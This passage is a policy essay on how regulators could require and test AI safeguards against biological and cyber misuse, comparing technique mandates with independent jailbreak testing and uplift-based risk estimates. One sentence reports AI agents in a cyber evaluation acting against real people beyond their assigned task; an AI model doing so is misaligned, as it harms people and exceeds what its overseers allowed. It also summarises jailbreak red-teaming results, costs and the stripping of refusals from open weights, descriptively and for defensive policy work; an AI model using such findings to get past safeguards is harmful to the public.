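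*Certified Safe* proposes copying the way American regulators approve aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The regulator would then check the results, and would not have to name a safeguard at any stage.

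According to the proposal, such a system could fail if regulators don't know which requirements are enough, if nobody has a reliable experiment for testing them, or if a company avoids approval by using a model internally without releasing it. The SAFE AI draft covers internal deployment, though inspectors would still have to find out about it.

The value of approval also depends on who grants it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one such plan, argues that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the American testing center, allows. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. But CAISI had no permanent leader in November, which leaves some doubt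 that it could do this soon.

An understaffed regulator will probably rely on the company it regulates. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Those officials had decades of experience and a good understanding of how planes fail. AI regulators would have neither at first, so their early approvals would be weaker evidence of safety than people might assume.

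Independent testing can have some effect even when the testers have no legal power to block a release. After SecureBio reported weak refusals in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a much stricter one. But no law required OpenAI to give SecureBio access or fix the problem. A less cooperative developer could have done neither, and outsiders might never have known.

The government can also act before a catastrophe and without a published standard, as it did when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5. That isn't a good model for regulation, though, because developers can't prepare for an unwritten standard. Regulators must be accountable for their decisions too, and the public can't tell whether they are applying an unwritten standard fairly.

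### How a developer can comply and still cause harm

Technique mandates also have an accountability problem. Under a rule that requires only refusal training, a model as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would pass inspection. If someone then used the model to cause serious harm, the developer could say that it did what the law required, and the victims might reasonably ask why the government had approved such a weak safeguard.

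Zuccollo and Hensen make the general point that prescriptive rules fail when their assumptions turn out to be incomplete. Responsibility then shifts towards whoever wrote the rule. This can be fair for a building code, because officials often know from long experience that a given wall keeps the rain out. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI safeguards, so mandating a particular technique would make officials responsible for a choice they are poorly placed to make.

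A technique mandate holds developers accountable for using the technique. An inspector can prove in a day that a required safeguard is missing, before anyone gets hurt and without arguing about what "reasonable" means. The inspector can do much less about a company that has the required safeguards if they don't work. Among developers able to build a dangerous model, ineffective safeguards are probably more common than missing ones.

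## Writing a robustness requirement that can be tested and updated

To catch a company whose safeguards are in place but don't work, an inspector has to measure how well they resist attack. Both arguments depend on whether such measurements are good enough to put in a rule. Testers mostly measure how often a model refuses plain questions, how often attacks succeed, how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or how much the answers would help an attacker. Measures that are easier to take tend to reveal less about catastrophic misuse.

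### Four measures of robustness

A tester can measure the refusal rate on plain harmful questions in an afternoon, and a second tester with the same questions will get nearly the same result. Adding harmless questions exposes a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines both kinds of question with a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. The attack test is important because a model can score perfectly on the plain harmful questions and very poorly under attack, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

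*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with harmful prompts, first unaltered and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points that the paper calls the *resilience gap*.

A regulator shouldn't set a limit on that gap alone, because a model that gives unsafe answers to 40% of prompts, disguised or not, has a gap of zero. Three of the five larger models did better under attack, perhaps because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak or didn't understand the disguised request. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the overall average describes neither group well. The automated graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

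Evaluators can also report the result as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. These scores also depend on test conditions. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) warns that testing a model only in its default state can miss weaknesses that appear in other states.

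Expert time is closer to what a regulator wants to know, since it measures how much work a capable attacker would have to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested, but some took much more work than others. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on one leading model. On another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak.

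The improvement didn't extend to everything. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content, and reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defenses. More capable models were not reliably more robust, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

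A newer figure comes from 2026, when the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, which developers usually defend more heavily, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the test, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

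Testers can also automate the search for jailbreaks and report how much it costs to find one. FAR.AI, the group that tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

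A specialist might have to spend a different amount. At $200 an hour, the six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5 would have cost $1,200. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. The definition of "universal" varies. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while Anthropic's public challenge required answers to all eight questions, so a rule that prohibited universal jailbreaks without defining them would lead to disputes about every test.

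The help an attacker gains, often called *uplift*, is the measure closest to actual harm. The UK AI Security Institute compared two groups of non-experts writing laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, one using AI models and the other only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out, so the study measured only part of the danger.

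Uplift studies take human volunteers and a lot of time, so no regulator could repeat one for every model update. Grading each jailbreak by its consequences takes less work. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to use. This would separate a jailbreak that produces an embarrassing answer from one that gives an amateur reliable help with a weapon.

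### What 300 questions can prove

A refusal count can prove little. In the Chinese standard's reference test, for example, a 95% pass mark on 300 questions allows 15 failures.

Suppose instead that a model refuses all 300 questions. Its true failure rate could still be close to 1%, because a model that fails at random on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The statistical shortcut is the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

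The same arithmetic applies to an attacker. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts against a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Against a model that fails 5% of the time, which would pass the Chinese test more than half the time, 59 attempts give the same chance.

A regulator could ask more questions, and would need about 30,000 without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a model fails less than once in 10,000. Software could do this easily, but the result would still apply only to plain questions, and a determined attacker won't stick to those.

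Real attempts are also not independent of each other. Repeating a refused request gains little, and the company may ban the account. But a determined attacker copies what worked for other people and concentrates on the weakest point, so the safeguard's failures are not random.

Two models that each fail on 1% of the prompts in a test can differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit. If one fails at random, an attacker who wants ten answers needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the other fails whenever someone uses a particular style of prompt, which makes up 1% of the test, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to find that style and nine more to get the remaining answers. If the attacker posts the style online, the next person needs only ten attempts. A rule about catastrophic misuse should therefore limit the worst result a capable tester can produce, not the average over a question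 bank.

Expert hours are a better basis for that limit, but a test can still miss a jailbreak by chance. Suppose that experts need 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and that their chance of finding it is the same in every hour of searching. A 20-hour test would miss it about 61% of the time (e^(−20/40)), and a 100-hour test about 8% of the time. To be 95% confident that the average is above 40 hours, testers would have to search for about 120 hours without success, by the same rule of three. A regulator therefore has to pay for roughly three times as many hours of testing as the average it wants to establish.

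### Turning hours into an estimate of risk

Nobody can say whether 40 hours is enough without some idea of who the attackers are and how long they would persist. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for answering this:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. Describe all the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective.
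3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either produce some of it or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

This is effectively a process duty. The developer makes the final decision, but the UK AI Security Institute sees value in showing the reasoning to outsiders. In a post accompanying the institute's later work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, staff say that thresholds on measurements of how well the safeguards work would make that decision more transparent.

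*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might derive a threshold from the hours red-teamers spend. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers record how many they get answered and how long it takes. When the developer would have banned a red-teamer's account, it tells them so and adds time to their score, but leaves the account open because a ban would interrupt the search. A separate team estimates how much time to add by finding out how hard it is to get a new account.

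The researchers then put these times into an *uplift model*. Someone who needs *r* answers from an unguarded model and can use *Q* answers a day needs *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time spent getting past them. The attacker's chance of success is the same as before but arrives later, and more people will have given up by then. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

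where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers persist. The uplift is *R* with the guarded model minus *R* with no model at all.

As a simplified example, suppose two people a year attempt an attack, and a successful attack would cause $10 billion in damage. Anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gives up early has none.

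| | Time needed | Share who persist that long | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 200 days | 5% | $100 million |
| Unguarded model | 60 days | 50% | $1 billion |
| Guarded model | 150 days | 10% | $200 million |

The unguarded model adds $900 million a year in expected damage and the guarded one $100 million. A regulator with a $150 million threshold would allow only the guarded model.

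The developer has to keep recalculating the risk after release, when many more people will be looking for jailbreaks. In the safety case, the developer keeps paying red-teamers and commits to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still had a lot of work to do. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. It would be much too long for attacks that can be completed in a few days, which may include some cyberattacks.

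The case covers only novices with less than $30,000, not experts or states, and only models that the developer hosts. The researchers also call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. In the example above, if eight people a year attempted an attack instead of two, the guarded model would add $400 million and fail, although its safeguards hadn't changed. A developer that chose its own figure could easily pick one that let its model pass. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the number of attempts, the damage they cause and attackers' persistence itself, so that companies' results differ only because of what their models can do and how long testers need to get past the safeguards.

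### One duty in four forms

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping people build biological weapons. It might consider these drafts:

1. The developer must train the model to refuse requests for such help.
2. The developer must keep the risk of such help at an acceptable level.
3. The developer must use refusal training and classifiers, or prove that a substitute protects equally well.
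4. Before release and every six months afterwards, independent experts must spend 120 hours trying to get reliable help from the model, with the same access as the public. The developer may not release a model that fails. If a released model fails, the developer must fix it or restrict access within 30 days.

Two imaginary companies have to comply with the law. Hostco runs its model on its own servers, with mediocre refusals and very good classifiers. An expert would need 400 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, though nobody knows this yet. Openco's model refuses nearly every plain question about weapons, but the company publishes the weights, and someone with modest skill can remove the refusals in an afternoon. Without safeguards, either model would seriously help a novice. Hostco's model is therefore fairly safe and Openco's isn't, and the law can change that only by changing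 what the companies do.

The refusal draft is easy to enforce, but it doesn't distinguish between Openco and Hostco. An inspector can confirm from training records and a short test that both comply, so Openco has no reason to change anything. Hostco could even be penalized for something fairly safe, such as giving vetted scientists a version that refuses less while monitoring them more closely.

Under the acceptable-risk draft, Hostco probably complies and Openco probably doesn't, but a regulator would struggle to prove either. Openco could argue that few people want to build such weapons, that most of them would fail and that similar models are already available. Companies' own documents may not help the regulator much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework only 25% for proof that its safeguards would be sufficient, because the company left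 that judgment for an internal advisory group to make later.

Officials can also improvise. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how the US government had no settled process and conveyed its doubts about Fable's safeguards informally. The regulator could instead define "acceptable" with an uplift model and fixed inputs, but the draft would then be a measurable requirement.

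Hostco complies with the list draft immediately. Openco could include a classifier in its download and claim to comply too, even though any user can leave it out. If the drafters respond by requiring safeguards that users can't switch off, Openco has to prove that it has an equal substitute. Its best candidate is probably data filtering, but testers measure filtering by the cost of retraining the model and classifiers by the hours needed to find a jailbreak. Somebody would have to convert both measures into the same unit, such as the attacker's total time and money. The EU's substitution rule for encryption doesn't have this problem.

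The list draft does put the burden of proof on the developer, which is useful when officials know little. A regulator can reject a substitute safeguard for lack of evidence, without having to show that the safeguard is weak. But this also hurts a company with a better safeguard that nobody knows how to measure yet.

Under the testing draft, Openco fails because the testers get its weights, as the public would, and remove the refusals on the first day. Hostco has about a 74% chance of passing (e^(−120/400)), so even a company with strong safeguards would fail about one test in four. This is a good reason to make developers who fail fix the problem and retake the test, and to reserve large fines for those that don't. But careless developers shouldn't get unlimited retests, because a weak model will eventually pass by chance.

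A failed test is strong evidence because the testers can show the regulator a working jailbreak, but a pass establishes only that an expert would probably need more than 40 hours on average to find one. Attackers may spend far more time than that on a popular service in its first week, so the 30-day deadline for fixes matters as much as the test.

The draft needs two more details. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging each major deployment separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Otherwise Hostco could pass with its classifiers on and license the model to a partner that runs it without them. GovAI also recommends reporting how many harmless prompts the safeguards block, which would expose a company that passed by refusing all biology questions.

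| Draft | Hostco | Openco | What a regulator could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use refusal training | Complies | Complies | That the training took place |
| Keep risk acceptable | Probably complies | Probably doesn't | Very little, until someone defines "acceptable" |
| Use listed techniques or prove an equal substitute | Complies | Complies on paper, or must prove a substitute | That a technique or a proof is missing |
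| Withstand independent testing | Passes about three times in four | Fails | That a model failed; with less certainty, that it is robust |

The main objection to the testing draft is that it could amount to a ban on open-weight models with dangerous biological abilities. Filtering might not be enough for Openco to pass, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable text could undo it cheaply. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should decide on one openly rather than enact it unintentionally through a testing rule. The legislature could also have the testers measure how much a model adds to what is already available, as in an uplift model. Openco might then pass if equally capable models were already in circulation.

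Repeated testing is also much less useful for open-weight models, because the company can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Openco's pre-release test would need a larger safety margin to cover every attack invented while anyone still uses the model.

### Keeping the requirement up to date

The testing draft lets Hostco replace its classifiers whenever it likes, so it doesn't lock in a particular safeguard. It could still lock in an outdated test, because the 120 hours, the definition of reliable help and the list of harms will all need revision as models and attackers improve.

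A legislature can set a date for reviewing the rule. If the rule expires on that date, officials have a strong reason to act, but any delay leaves the public without a rule. Keeping the rule in force avoids that gap, though its figures may be years old. The stalled American misuse guidelines suggest that an agency can easily miss a deadline, so it's probably safer to keep the old figures until new ones replace them and require the agency to explain publicly why it hasn't changed them.

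The legislature can also require by law that models withstand independent testing, and have the regulator maintain a separate list of the harms, hours and attackers' resources that the tests must cover. Officials could then change a figure in weeks without a new law. But they could also raise it too abruptly for any developer to prepare, or quietly lower it after lobbying, so they should normally have to publish changes in advance. The Chinese committee kept revising its text but did not change the pass marks, so a list outside the law helps only if somebody is responsible for reviewing the numbers.

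A "state of the art" clause like the European Code's becomes stricter as safeguards improve, without any amendment, but it needs an agreed benchmark. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a fairly concrete one, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers' safeguards already stop in practice, so a company that fails can't easily claim that meeting the standard was impossible.

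The standard is a minimum, though, and FAR.AI warns that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. The standard leaves out new attacks that nobody can stop yet, which may be the most dangerous ones. It also lets the best-funded companies determine the level of defense expected of everyone, and some of their defenses work only on hosted models.

Tests become outdated even faster than rules, because developers can train their models on any attack they know about. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason, and Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to dispute a bad result, so Maple and colleagues let authorized auditors and trusted researchers inspect the underlying evidence. A regulator that could ban a model would need to offer similar access, and probably an appeal to a second team of testers.

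Old attacks are still worth running, because they can work on new models. Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on V4-Pro. A test could therefore have a published part, with known attacks that every developer should already block, and a secret part in which experts look for new ones. Keeping the published part the same for a few years would also help a regulator tell whether models had improved or the test had changed.

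### Testers and small firms

Testing would take fewer hours than it might seem. Suppose a regulator covers 20 models, tests each for four kinds of harm twice a year, and spends 120 hours on each test. That would take 19,200 hours a year, or about 12 full-time experts. If every major update required new tests and each model had five a year, the regulator would need about 30. Finding these experts would be harder than paying them, since few people are good at this work and AI companies want to hire them too.

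Relying on a few testing centers is also risky because one of them may have to pause its tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people, beyond their assigned task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most testing around October 1. If the law had required the institute to test every new model before release, officials would have had to hold back all new models in the meantime or let some through untested.

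Testers also need adequate access to the model. SecureBio asks developers for versions as close as possible to the one they will release, and for versions without safeguards, which show what an attacker would gain by getting past them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe further obstacles for independent researchers, including confidentiality agreements that stop them from publishing what they find and companies with an incentive to play down the results. Looking for jailbreaks can also violate a service's terms of use, and it isn't clear that existing legal protections for security researchers apply.

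A law could fix some of this cheaply by protecting approved testers from legal action and letting them report failures to the regulator. It should also require developers to give testers a final version to check. Otherwise, a company could claim to have fixed a jailbreak without anyone outside being able to confirm it, as happened with GPT-5.5. Developers could pay into a common fund that the regulator uses to hire testers, so that no company chooses its own.

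At $200 an hour, a 120-hour test costs $24,000 for each kind of harm, not counting the work of writing the questions and grading the answers. That is a tiny expense for OpenAI, but it could be a serious one for a ten-person firm that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals. It makes sense to exempt models that couldn't give serious help with causing harm even without safeguards, which would cover most small firms. Exempting firms because they are small would be a mistake, since a small company can host a very dangerous model.

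Automated testing can reduce the cost of checking safeguards. FAR.AI estimated that breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58, which suggests that a regulator could find the weakest safeguards for less than the price of an hour of expert time. It could run a similar test on every model first and bring in experts only for the models that the test failed to break.
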